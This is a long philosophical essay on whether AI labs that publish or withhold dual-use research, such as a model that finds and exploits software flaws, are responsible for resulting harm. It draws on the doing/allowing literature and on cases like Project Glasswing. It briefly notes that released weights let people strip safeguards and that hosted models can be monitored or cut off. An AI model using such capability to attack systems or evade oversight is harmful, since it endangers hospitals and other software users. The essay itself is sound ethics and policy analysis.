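# Moral responsibility for publishing or withholding dual-use AI research

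## What is being released, and what it means to answer for it

Dual-use research produces results that people can use for good or harm, with a risk of misuse serious enough to raise the question of whether to do or publish the work. Hähnel (2024) notes in *Conceptualizing dual use* that the term began in export control, as a label for civilian goods with a military use. In science, the classic cases come from nuclear physics. More recent discussion has centred on biology, especially after two research groups produced variants of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Artificial intelligence raises the same difficulty, since a program that finds security holes in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

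A researcher or laboratory with such a result can publish it, share it with a few others or withhold it. Many people feel that someone who publishes owes an explanation if harm follows, while someone who stays silent owes none because they have done nothing. Whether that feeling is sound depends partly on what is released and partly on what it means to "answer for" a choice.

### When research poses a dual-use problem

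In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas defines the dual-use problem by three conditions. First, someone is deciding whether to pursue a project or policy that will probably create new scientific knowledge or spread existing knowledge. Second, people could use that knowledge in both morally desirable and morally undesirable ways. Third, the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether the person deciding may go ahead.

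For Douglas, the "someone" can be a scientist, a journal editor or a policymaker. It can also be a government or a whole scientific community, if groups can act as agents. Because creating and spreading knowledge both count, an AI laboratory can face the problem twice, when it decides whether to train a model and when it decides what to do with the finished one.

Asking whether people could use the knowledge well or badly is a very weak test, since even a better way to compress images could help both a hospital archive and a blackmailer. The condition about risk narrows the category much more, because it excludes cases where the answer is clear. Nobody seriously doubts that the inventor of an image compression method may publish it, and for a plainly disastrous project the answer is clearly no. In the cases between, other considerations can matter besides good and bad uses. Douglas allows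 that the knowledge may be valuable in itself, or that the researcher may have made commitments, such as a promise to publish.

Other definitions differ in what they cover. Hähnel sets out four, including the civil-or-military test and the European Union's legal definition for export control, which covers software. A ransomware gang is hard to classify under a civil-or-military test because it is neither an army nor an ordinary civilian user. A definition based only on whether a thing can serve good and bad purposes covers the gang's use, but it also covers kitchen scissors. Douglas's condition about risk avoids both problems.

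His definition refers to knowledge, and a trained model is an artefact, but applying the definition to models extends it only slightly. Douglas argues by comparing scientific knowledge to tools such as weapons or industrial chemicals, whose makers most people expect to think about misuse, and a model is already a tool.

Anyone who reasonably appears to face a dual-use problem has what Douglas calls a "deliberative burden", meaning that she may not simply ignore the problem. She can carry out a use assessment, in which she estimates how people are likely to use the knowledge and judges, partly on that basis, whether she may proceed. Or she can try to escape the problem by changing her circumstances, for instance by developing a safeguard that prevents the misuse but still allows the good uses. Douglas argues against scientific isolationism, his name for the position of scientists who deny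 having any such burden.

### From an idea to the weights

The least a developer can release is an idea, for example that a language model finds more software flaws when it can run the code it is inspecting. Readers then know what to try but must still build everything themselves. A full method also gives the training data, the settings and the order of the steps, so a competent team with enough computing power can try to reproduce the result. The developer cannot recall an idea or a method after releasing it. A journal may retract a paper, but readers keep their copies and what they remember. Hähnel observes that knowledge crosses borders with few barriers and easily escapes control.

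Releasing code spares recipients much of the programming, though how much depends on what is released with it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that outsiders can do little with code that relies on software libraries available only inside one organisation. If the release includes training code but no trained model, recipients must also pay for the training. The developer can delete the public copy but not the copies others have made.

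People can use a hosted model without ever holding a copy of it. They type requests into a web page or send them through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls another, and the developer's machines return the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes plain API access from access that also lets users fine-tune the model, or train it further for their own needs. Its examples are Anthropic's Claude 4 for the first and OpenAI's GPT-5 for the second.

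A developer that hosts its model keeps some control over it after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user or discontinue the model. Hosted access is therefore the one form of release that a developer can end, but ending it does not undo earlier use. An attack program that a user has already obtained still works after the account is closed. Monitoring is also limited. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) grant that API providers can monitor usage but call their view of what happens downstream narrow.

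Publishing the weights releases the model itself. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them, run the model privately, fine-tune it for another purpose, remove its safeguards, build it into an agent that operates other software, and share the altered version. The *MAIAM* paper stresses that none of this requires the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge. The developer also cannot recall the copies, which is why Tse and colleagues describe open-weight release as one-directional.

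This order, from idea to weights, is only a rough guide to how much a given person gains. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on whether people have the money, equipment and skill to use it. They calculated in early 2025 that running even a reduced-precision version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then among the best open-weight models, took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors. At about $25,000 each, the processors alone would cost about $200,000, before the cost of servers. Small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. Someone with no technical training and no budget gets far more from a free chat page than from a huge file of weights. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

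A published idea can't be taken back any more than published model weights can, so weights are less unusual in this respect than they may seem. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where weights become public, citing the loss of any power to rescind access. Weights differ from ideas in how much work remains for the recipient, who has very little left to do with the weights but nearly all of it with only the idea.

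### A laboratory with a flaw-finding model

Take an invented laboratory. It has trained a model that finds exploitable flaws in widely used software such as browsers, operating systems and the programs that hold hospital records. A flaw is exploitable when an outsider can use it to make the software do something its owner does not want, like giving up private data. For each flaw the model produces a description and a working demonstration. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the software, can use that output to close the hole. A criminal can use it to get in. The laboratory has four options:

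- (a) publish a paper on the method;
- (b) publish the model's weights;
- (c) give selected defenders access to the model and keep the weights;
- (d) tell no one and use the model itself.

Anthropic has faced a predicament like the fictitious laboratory's. In April 2026 it announced that its model Mythos Preview had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026), the company thought the risk of misuse was too high to release the model to the public. It chose something close to option (c), a scheme named Project Glasswing, which gave the model to partners including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

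OpenAI likewise released GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security researchers, on 5 November 2026. PCQuest's *GPT-6 Cyber shows how AI is changing vulnerability research* relays results from the company that show both uses in one system. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, many of which Mozilla has since fixed. They also produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that let someone with limited access to a machine gain more.

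Option (b) has a weaker counterpart. The security firm Forescout tested 50 models and named Kimi K2.5, from the open-weight developer Moonshot AI, as one of the two most capable. Both could find and exploit flaws without elaborate instructions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. Forescout sells security products, so it has some interest in alarming results. Its spokesman conceded that such models may not match Mythos in scale, speed or quality.

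Two of the options do not fit neatly under "publish" or "withhold". In option (c) the laboratory releases the model to some people and withholds it from everyone else, including maintainers it did not pick, so it may have to answer for both decisions. In option (d) the laboratory tells the outside world nothing but uses the model to secure its own products or to win contracts, so it is doing more than withholding.

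### Four senses of "responsible"

If harm follows from one of these choices and somebody says that the laboratory is responsible, they could mean at least four things. The legal philosopher Antony Duff distinguishes them in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), mostly using the example of a damaged car.

A driver loses consciousness in a fit that nobody could have foreseen, and his car rolls into a parked one. He made a **causal contribution** to the damage, but not as an agent, so he can deny responsibility altogether.

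Another driver swerves into the parked car to avoid a small boy who has run into the road. The driver is **answerable** for this, because it was something he did and the car's owner may fairly demand that he explain it. He has a good answer, since sparing the boy mattered more than sparing the car. If he walked off without explaining, the owner could criticise him for that, even though he was right to swerve.

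If the driver instead swerves to avoid a snail, he can explain why, but his reason does not justify the damage, so he is **blameworthy**.

To be **legally liable** is to be open to a penalty or a claim under the law. Someone can be liable without being to blame. Duff notes that in England it was an offence to cause polluting matter to enter protected waters, even for someone who could not reasonably have known that he was doing so. Conversely, a careless guest who breaks a vase deserves some blame, but carelessness is often not enough for a criminal conviction.

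For dual-use research, the important step is from being answerable to being blameworthy. Duff holds that answerability creates a presumption of blame, which the person can defeat with a justification (it was right to do it) or an excuse (it was not right, but I was not at fault). He also holds that in everyday morality people must answer even for harm they cause by innocent accident. In English food law, once a prosecutor shows that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, the shopkeeper must answer for it, but she escapes conviction if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. A publisher of dual-use research might be in a similar position, with an honest use assessment, made before release, as part of the defence. One weakness of this parallel is that publishing research, unlike selling unsafe food, is not ordinarily presumed wrong.

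In *Answering for Crime*, Duff (2007) treats responsibility as a relation to those who have the standing to call one to account. It is obvious who has that standing in the case of the damaged car, but not in the case of a model that anyone in the world may download.

### Three questions in place of one

Suppose the laboratory chose option (b), and a criminal gang downloaded the weights, used them to find a hole in a hospital's records system and stole the files. The laboratory contributed causally to the theft, and the patients can fairly ask why it published the weights. It may be able to reply that maintainers used the same weights to close far more holes than criminals exploited. If that is true and the laboratory had good reason to expect it, the laboratory may be answerable for the theft without being to blame for it. Its legal liability would depend on the country and the statute.

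In another version of the case, the laboratory chose option (d), and the gang found the flaw without its help, months after the laboratory's model had listed it. The patients might still want to ask why the laboratory kept the flaw to itself, but it is less obvious that they are entitled to a reply. The examples in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* do not settle the matter, because none concerns a person who merely fails to prevent a harm that somebody else causes. Duff does consider a driver who is to blame for neglecting to maintain his car, but there the driver's own car does the damage.

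To ask whether publishers are responsible in a way that withholders are not is therefore to ask three questions:

1. Must the publisher justify publishing?
2. Must the withholder justify withholding?
3. If both must, is one burden heavier than the other, or different in kind?

Someone who holds publishers answerable for their choice can hold withholders answerable too, without treating the two burdens as equal. One burden is heavier if it takes stronger reasons to meet it. Perhaps a publisher must show that the likely benefits clearly outweighed the likely misuse, while a withholder needs only a decent reason, such as the cost of preparing a safe release. The burdens differ in kind if they rest on different duties or are owed to different people. A publisher may owe an account to those harmed by misuse, under a duty not to harm, while a withholder may owe one to those the work would have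 protected, under a duty to help.

Someone who judges choices purely by their expected results will ask both the publisher and the withholder to show that the alternative would have been worse. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it will ask more of the publisher, provided that publishing weights that a gang later misuses counts as doing harm.

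## Whether release counts as doing harm, enabling it or allowing it

Common-sense morality treats doing harm as harder to justify than allowing it. Philosophers call this the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) traces the name to Warren Quinn's 1989 work.

Fiona Woollard, a philosopher at the University of Southampton, illustrates the doctrine with two cases in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. In the first, a rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a boulder rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped. If she stops to free him, the other two will die. Intuitively, she may drive on. In the second, the boulder blocks her road, and she can get past in time only by pushing it down the slope onto Charlie. Intuitively, she may not do this, although in both cases one man dies and two live.

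### Acts and omissions

Whether someone does harm is a different question from whether she acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives two examples. In Philippa Foot's, an actor does harm by an omission when he spoils a performance by failing to turn up. In Jonathan Bennett's, a benefactor allows harm by an act when she calls her attorney to cancel a direct debit and a starving child dies as a result. Some philosophers dispute both classifications, but the examples show why we cannot assume that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is the same as the distinction between acting and not acting.

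A similar case would arise if a laboratory set its server to post a model's weights on Friday unless somebody cancelled. The laboratory would release the model by omission if nobody cancelled, and would have to act to withhold it. Knowing whether somebody clicked an upload button therefore helps very little in deciding whether a release does harm, enables it or allows it.

A laboratory cannot show that it merely allowed harm by saying that it intended none, or that misuse was only probable. A driver who runs someone over by accident has still killed him. A poisoner whose victim dies has killed him, even if he had a 20% chance of surviving.

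### Four accounts of the difference

Foot, whose article of 1967 opened the modern debate, thought of a harm as the end of a sequence of events and asked how the agent stands to that sequence. She distinguished four relations:

- *initiating*: setting the sequence going, for instance by pushing a boulder towards Charlie;
- *sustaining*: keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, for instance by giving a slowing boulder another shove;
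- *enabling*: removing a barrier that would have stopped it, such as a log across the slope;
- *forbearing to prevent*: not stepping in to stop it, as when the rescue worker drives past.

In Foot's view, people who start or sustain a harmful sequence of events do harm, and people who enable one or refrain from preventing it merely allow harm. She based the moral difference on rights. Our rights against interference are generally stronger than our rights to other people's help, and doing harm interferes with people.

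Foot's account has a gap, which Quinn exposed with the example of a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. He has allowed the death, yet it seems odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before he left. Woollard replies that the harmful sequence need not start before the agent acts, as long as it is suitably independent of the agent's behaviour, but she grants that Foot never explains what makes a sequence independent. The gap matters for AI research. A gang that has spent months looking for a way into a hospital's network seems to be an independent threat, so a laboratory whose released weights help the gang would only be enabling harm. If the gang turned to crime because the tool was free, its attack is not independent of the release in the same way, and it is unclear how Foot should classify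 the release.

Quinn asked which of the agent's contributions most directly explains the harm. She does harm if that contribution is an action and allows it if it is an inaction. The rescue worker who passes Charlie is acting, since she is driving, but her driving explains his death only by explaining why she did not stop. Bennett objected that Quinn leaves "action" and "inaction" unexplained. Quinn does not say why failing to help Charlie is not an action, or why pushing the boulder cannot be described as the inaction of not leaving it where it was.

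Bennett's own test is to ask how many of the movements open to an agent would have resulted in the harm. If only a few would have, she does harm, and if most would have, she allows it. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because almost anything else he might have done would have left it alive. The test goes wrong when keeping still is one of the few options that would lead to the harm. In an example of Quinn's, dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit and set off a fatal explosion unless Henry moves. Nearly any movement would save the victim, so by Bennett's test Henry does harm by sitting still, though intuitively he only allows it. Bennett answered that we misjudge such cases because, in ordinary life, keeping still is rarely the only way to bring about a result.

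Woollard developed Foot's idea of a sequence, and she restates her account in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023). On her account, an agent does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from her behaviour to the victim. Positive facts, such as that a boulder rolled, are substantial, but negative facts, such as that nothing stood in its way, usually are not. The exceptions are negative facts that go against something everybody takes for granted, such as that other people leave our property alone while we are using it.

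In *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019), Woollard gives the example of Bob, who has a snakebite and will die unless he drives to hospital at once. The only car stands between a rolling boulder and Victor, who cannot get away. If Bob owns the car, he merely allows Victor's death by taking it, and he may do so. If Victor owns it, Bob does harm by taking it, and he may not. Woollard defends the distinction by appealing to what it means for something to be ours. My body would not really be mine if others were allowed to damage it whenever they gained more than I lost, or if I had to let them use it whenever they needed it more. An obvious worry is that this puts great weight on property. Woollard acknowledges the objection that nobody has a special claim to a car when a life is at stake, and has replied to it at length elsewhere.

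### Taking away a barrier

Publishing a secret may look like enabling in Foot's sense, since the secrecy was an obstacle to the criminals. Philosophers disagree more about this kind of case than about any other. Many of the standard examples come from McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993).

Stopping something that would save a life seems to be killing in some cases and only letting die in others. Suppose someone jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy seems to kill the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, the firefighter seems only to let the jumper die. Similarly, an enemy who switches off a patient's respirator seems to kill the patient, while a doctor who does so with official permission seems only to let the patient die. Or suppose a man learns that his accountant,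 through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away 10% of his income to save lives in a poor and remote village. If he phones to stop the payment, he too seems only to let people die. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, uses the name "Standard View" for the position in medical ethics that withdrawing life-sustaining treatment allows the patient to die.

All of these people remove a barrier by an action. Quinn and Bennett therefore class them all as doing harm, and have to explain away the impression that the man on the phone does not kill the villagers. Samuel Rickless holds that they all merely allow harm, a view usually ascribed to Foot as well, and thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. Woollard answers with a case that keeps the motive fixed. A private citizen takes away a net that would have saved someone else, to save his wife from another fire. Woollard thinks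 he allows the other person's death and acts permissibly if the net is his own, but does harm and acts wrongly if it belongs to that person.

McMahan and Woollard accordingly classify the cases one by one. Other philosophers put removing a barrier in a category of its own. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved, and considers it morally like allowing harm unless the resources the victim needs belong to someone other than the agent. Timothy Hall calls it denying resources, and thinks much depends on who has a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland keep the word "enabling" but place it between doing and allowing harm. They hold that people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it.

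### Secrecy and obscurity

On McMahan's account, someone who removes a protection merely allows harm if he provided it himself and it either still depends on him or has not yet begun to work. The firefighter merely allows harm because the net is his and has not caught anyone yet. So does the hospital, because its respirator, though already working, draws continuously on its resources. The enemy does not merely allow harm, because he provided neither the net nor the respirator.

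By these standards a laboratory that gives up its own secret merely allows harm, because it provided the secrecy and must constantly maintain it by guarding its servers, vetting its staff and forgoing the benefits of publishing. An employee who leaks the weights without permission would count as doing harm, like the enemy at the respirator, because he neither provided the secrecy nor acts for the laboratory that did.

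*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) raises a difficulty for McMahan's view that protection can depend on its provider even when he need do nothing further, so long as it uses resources that properly belong to him. Resources that properly belong to someone are resources he may rightfully use as he likes. The paper therefore suggests that McMahan may call some withdrawals "letting die" because he already thinks them permissible. On the paper's own analysis, anyone who lets something happen leaves things as they are, so disconnecting a patient causes death whoever owns the machine, though causing death in this way need not be wrong. The objection has particular force against a laboratory that says it merely withdrew protection that was its own to withdraw, because this defence assumes that the laboratory was entitled to publish, which is the point in dispute.

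There is also a second barrier, obscurity, which the laboratory did not provide. Before anyone trained the flaw-finding model, nobody knew about the hole in the hospital's records system. This protection required no effort from anyone and was already working. A laboratory that publishes weights capable of finding the hole gives up its own secrecy, but it also destroys the obscurity, which counts as doing harm on McMahan's three factors. Defenders of publication can reply that obscurity is a poor barrier, which any competent attacker may get through next month. In that case release would add less harm, but the laboratory would still be removing a barrier it did not provide rather than withdrawing its own aid.

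### Supplying the means

A larger weakness in the comparison with nets and respirators is that the laboratory built the capability that its secrecy protects people from. In the net and respirator cases, the agent stops protecting the victim from a fire or disease that the agent did not cause.

In 1993 McMahan wrote that a person who withdraws his own aid lets the victim die, provided he did not cause the victim to need it. He later dropped this condition. Suppose someone infects a victim, keeps him alive by connecting the victim to his own body, and then disconnects himself. McMahan came to think that the disconnecting is in itself only letting die, although it may turn the earlier infecting into a killing. Training a model differs from infecting someone because it endangers nobody while the weights stay secure. In *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994), McMahan also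 considers a person who ducks, so that a threat strikes someone else. Ducking is ordinarily a way of allowing harm and escapes the special presumption against doing harm, but not if the person who ducks culpably caused the threat.

Barry and Øverland have an example closer to the laboratory's position. A rock holds a cart in place at the top of a hill. Sue removes the rock, and the cart rolls down and injures Bill. They class this as doing harm, because a complete causal process runs from Sue's action to the injury. If the cart is already rolling and Sue removes a rock that would have stopped it, they say she only enables the harm. The laboratory is like Sue if she had also built the cart and hauled it up the hill.

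The example still leaves out the criminal. Suppose Sue builds the cart and leaves it on the hilltop for anyone to use, and a stranger who hates Bill aims it at him and pushes. Sue has supplied the tool that the stranger uses to do harm, but she has not pushed the cart or removed anything that was holding it back. This case fits none of Foot's four relations well, but it does fit Barry and Øverland's definition of enabling, which covers any case where something the agent did is relevant to the harm but no complete causal process connects the two.

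It is hard to say whether a complete process connects a laboratory to a theft, because Barry and Øverland explain such processes in terms of the transfer or release of energy. Woollard objects that a bank transfer or the enactment of a law can also be part of an unbroken sequence leading to a result. A download followed by an intrusion might be another such sequence, unless the gang's own decision to steal breaks it.

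### When the machine carries out the attack

If a gang types one instruction and an AI agent finds a security flaw, breaks in and copies files, the agent is the immediate cause of the harm. Woollard examines a similar situation in *The New Trolley Problem*, where driverless cars do harm that their designers and owners do not carry out themselves.

Woollard begins with a case from Quinn. A passenger on his way to rescue five people could stop the train before it hits a man on the track, but he lets it run on to reach the five in time. Quinn thinks the passenger does harm through the train, because he controls it and intends it to continue. Woollard doubts both conditions. If someone sees a log rolling towards his enemy and gladly leaves it alone when he could stop it with a stone, he has some control and a bad intention, but he merely allows harm. And a driver who freezes while her car skids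 into a pedestrian has no such intention, yet we treat her as doing what the car does.

Nobody has quite the same relation to a driverless car as a driver has to an ordinary one. Woollard concludes that existing concepts may not settle who, if anyone, does the harm when a driverless car kills, and that society may have to adopt conventions to settle it. In her view, a driverless car taking a patient to hospital still must not run over a pedestrian stuck in its path, and any convention that permitted this would be bad.

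If her reasoning carries over to AI models, a laboratory that hosts its model resembles the driver more closely than one that has handed over the weights, because it still runs the machine during an attack and could stop it. Hosting could then put the laboratory nearer to doing the harm in the attacks that get through, even if it prevents many others. This result is awkward because the control that gives the laboratory more to answer for also lets it prevent harm.

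### The accounts applied to the four options

The hypothetical laboratory from the previous section could (a) publish its method, (b) publish the weights, (c) give selected defenders access or (d) use the model privately. A gang may use what the laboratory released, which under (c) it may have obtained from a dishonest partner. Or a gang may rob a hospital that the laboratory could have helped but did not, because it chose (d) or left that hospital out of (c). The second column of the table gives the philosophers' own verdicts on removing a barrier. They were not writing about AI research, so the last two columns are extrapolations from what they say.

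| Account | Removing a barrier (their own verdict) | A gang uses the release: (a), (b) or a rogue partner under (c) (extrapolated) | A hospital goes without help: (d), or left out of (c) (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Allowing, as usually read | Allowing, if the gang was already a threat; otherwise unclear | Allowing |
| Quinn | Doing | Doing | Allowing |
| Bennett | Doing | Doing, but no worse in itself than allowing | Allowing |
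| Woollard | Depends on whose barrier it is | Doing, unless the gang's choice breaks the sequence | Allowing |
| McMahan | Depends on the three factors | Allowing, as regards the laboratory's secrecy; doing, as regards the flaw's obscurity | Allowing |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabling | Enabling, unless the causal process is complete | Allowing |

On every account, then, a laboratory that withholds merely allows the harm it could have prevented, and the accounts differ only about release. They also treat a published method and published weights alike, although a gang needs far more skill and money to exploit the method, because they classify contributions by kind and hardly at all by size. To judge whether its paper is more defensible than its weights, a laboratory will have to compare how much each adds to the gang's abilities.

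### How people classify such cases

Philosophers' intuitions about carts may not be widely shared. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014), in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, ran three experiments, each with 240 American users of the online labour platform MTurk. Each participant read one case, in which John pushes a cart that injures Tom (Push), fails to stop a rolling cart (Stayback), puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape (Interpose), or removes a rock that would have stopped the cart (Remove). Each case had two versions, each read by 30 people. In one, John knew what would happen and could easily have avoided it, while in the other he did not know and could not have been expected to.

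In one experiment, participants had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". When John knew about the danger, 83% said that he did harm in the Push case, 63% in Remove and 10% in Stayback. A second group could also choose "enabling harm", and a third group rated from 1 to 7 whether John should compensate Tom.

| Case | Chose "enabling", John knew | Chose "enabling", John could not know | Compensation, John knew | Compensation, John could not know |
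|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 13% | 53% | 6.17 | 4.87 |
| Stayback | 20% | 17% | 4.27 | 2.63 |
| Interpose | 53% | 77% | 6.00 | 2.60 |
| Remove | 37% | 63% | 5.87 | 2.50 |

The researchers take these results as support for a third category. People who read that John knowingly removed a barrier thought he owed almost as much compensation as if he had knowingly pushed the cart. If he removed it unknowingly, they thought he owed no more than someone who had unknowingly failed to help. If the pattern extends to research, the public will judge a laboratory that foresaw misuse much as it judges someone who does harm, and will be lenient towards one that could not have foreseen it.

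The classifications are weaker evidence. In the Remove case, when John knew about Tom, "enabling" received only one more response than "doing". Barry and Øverland maintain, in the work that Woollard discusses, that a clear case of doing harm remains one whatever the agent knew. But with "enabling" as an option, the share of people who said that John did harm in Push fell from 80% to 33% if he could not have known about Tom. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found in 2008 that people are readier to call behaviour "doing" when they think it morally bad. Someone who considers a release reckless may therefore say that the laboratory did the harm because she already blames it, in which case her choice of word is not an independent reason for blame.

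None of the cases includes someone who picks up a tool and decides to misuse it, so the experiments test removing barriers to harm rather than supplying the means for it. They also do not address omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by omissions to equal or smaller harm caused by acts.

### Whether the distinction has any moral weight

These distinctions would not matter if doing harm were no worse than allowing it. James Rachels argues in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. He is best known for a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in a bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels infers that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. When a killing is worse, something else must explain why, such as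 the killer's motive.

Frances Kamm doubts that we really judge the two men alike. If killing one of them could bring the boy back to life, she thinks it might be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Shelly Kagan instead attacks the inference, which assumes that a factor that matters anywhere must make the same difference everywhere, as if each feature of an act added a fixed amount to a total. Other equally well-matched pairs of cases suggest that killing is much worse than letting die, so the same reasoning could be used to prove Rachels wrong.

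Kagan is himself a critic of the distinction between doing and allowing harm. He argues that the most tempting ways of drawing it fail in unusual cases. In one, a king refuses food to a younger brother who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. The king plainly only let him die, but the king counts as having killed him if the test is whether the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed, because the brother would then have inherited the throne.

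Bennett also doubts that the distinction matters morally, even if his own test draws it correctly, because the test only measures whether many or few of the agent's possible movements would have led to the harm. He suggests that we think killing is worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid. Where the two are equally hard to avoid, and everything else is equal, he sees no moral difference between them. A laboratory can often avoid publishing with little effort, while preparing a safe release may take months of work. On Bennett's view, that difference would be a reason to judge the laboratory more harshly for publishing than for withholding, but the reason would disappear if withholding a result took as much effort as releasing it.

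Although McMahan distinguishes the cases carefully, he has similar misgivings. In a passage reproduced in the collection *doing and allowing*, he imagines choosing between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how one acts on that single occasion could matter more than the whole of the additional life lost.

Kamm replies with a runaway trolley that is heading for five people, while five others stand on a side track. It seems clear that a bystander must not turn the trolley, though she could do either if only outcomes counted. Quinn tries to explain this by arguing that if others could injure me whenever they stood to gain more than I would lose, I would have no real say over my own body, which would in effect belong to the community. For my body to be mine, my right not to be harmed must be able to override other people's greater needs. Frances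 Howard-Snyder objects that one could divide rights in other ways, for instance by favouring rights over the upper half of the body, and that Quinn has not shown why rights against interference should come first. Woollard tries to meet this objection with her argument about ownership, which gives the distinction between doing and allowing harm a better foundation than intuition alone. The argument works best for bodies. In her discussion of driverless cars, she accepts that our permission to withhold other resources is much weaker and depends more on social convention. A model is a resource of that kind, so a laboratory has less authority to refuse to share it than a person has to refuse to donate a kidney.

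### Harder to justify, but not always more blameworthy

Quinn has a separate answer to Rachels that bears directly on the publisher and the withholder. He claims that doing harm takes stronger reasons to justify than allowing it, but not that every case of doing harm is worse than the matching case of allowing it. Smith and Jones may therefore be equally bad if neither has any justification.

Quinn's example is the privacy of the home. A police officer needs less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your house without permission, so your right against the police is easier to override. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, morally worse than one by a citizen. Quinn thinks blame for violating a right depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right can be overridden.

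If publishing dangerous weights counts as doing harm, the publisher would need a stronger justification than someone who withholds them, though both could be answerable.

A laboratory that allows harm could be as blameworthy as one that contributes to it by releasing research, if neither can justify its conduct. One laboratory might post its model's weights to get ahead of a conference deadline, after its own staff have warned that criminals will use them against hospitals. Another might find a flaw that endangers the same hospitals and fail to warn them by email because a competitor sells the software and the scandal will be good for business. The second laboratory has only allowed harm, but if it foresaw as great a danger, Quinn's view gives no reason to blame it less, and its motive may be a reason to blame it more.

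## How far a misuser's own choice relieves the publisher

When a gang robs a hospital with the help of published weights, the laboratory that published them can reply that nobody made the gang do it. Several accounts of doing and enabling harm leave room for this reply, because they do not settle whether the gang's decision breaks the connection between the release and the theft. Set out in steps, the reply is:

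1. The gang stole the files freely and knew what it was doing.
2. What people do freely and knowingly is their own act.
3. So the laboratory is not responsible for the theft.

The laboratory's conclusion needs a further premise, that once somebody freely and knowingly does harm, nobody who contributed earlier is responsible for it. Without that premise, the laboratory can also be responsible for a theft that was the gang's own act, much as two people can each owe the whole of a joint debt.

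### Gewirth's principle of the intervening action

The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended a premise of this kind in 1981, in an argument that Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) reconstructs for students. In his example, terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, so he has to explain why Abrams would not then be responsible for thousands of deaths. He rejects three explanations: that Abrams does not intend the deaths, that Abrams only lets the people die, and that his refusal shows them no disrespect.

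Gewirth relies instead on the terrorists' choice. Suppose that A acts or fails to act, and C later suffers harm. In Gewirth's view, A is not responsible for the harm if B acts in between, knows the relevant circumstances, and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. He argues that B's action is the more direct cause and, unlike A's, is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs.

If the laboratory is A and the gang is B, Gewirth's principle relieves the laboratory of responsibility for what the gang does. It also relieves a laboratory that withheld something the hospital needed, because Gewirth applies the principle to inaction as well as action. If he is right, publishers and withholders do not differ in this respect.

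The principle seems to excuse too much. According to Pomona College's notes on a class discussion, it does not depend on anybody's rights, so it would relieve Abrams even if giving in would have violated none. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, argues that if the terrorists demanded only Abrams's parking space and he refused, it would be strange to say that he had no responsibility for the deaths. Green adds that if Abrams did torture his mother, his deliberate act would come between the terrorists' threat and her death. As Gewirth words the principle, the terrorists would then not be responsible for her death, which is absurd.

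One could restrict the principle to cases in which preventing the harm would mean violating a right. That restriction would need its own defence and would not help many publishers, since keeping weights private is not comparable to torturing someone. Gewirth's point about sufficient conditions is also doubtful. A gang's attack is sufficient for the theft only because the gang already has its tools. If the gang could not have broken in without the weights, their publication was as necessary for the theft as the attack was.

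### The arms maker, the chemical supplier and the borrowed knife

In each of three hypothetical cases, someone supplies a killer. An arms maker sells rifles to a police force, and an officer uses one to murder his wife. A chemical supplier sells a dictator the ingredients for poison gas. A man lends a knife to a neighbour who has just said he is going to kill his brother.

A killer's free choice is not enough by itself to relieve the supplier of blame. The officer, the dictator and the neighbour all kill freely and knowingly, yet almost everybody would blame the man who lent the knife, and few would blame the arms maker if it had no reason to suspect the officer. The suppliers differ in what they knew, or should have known, about the people they supplied.

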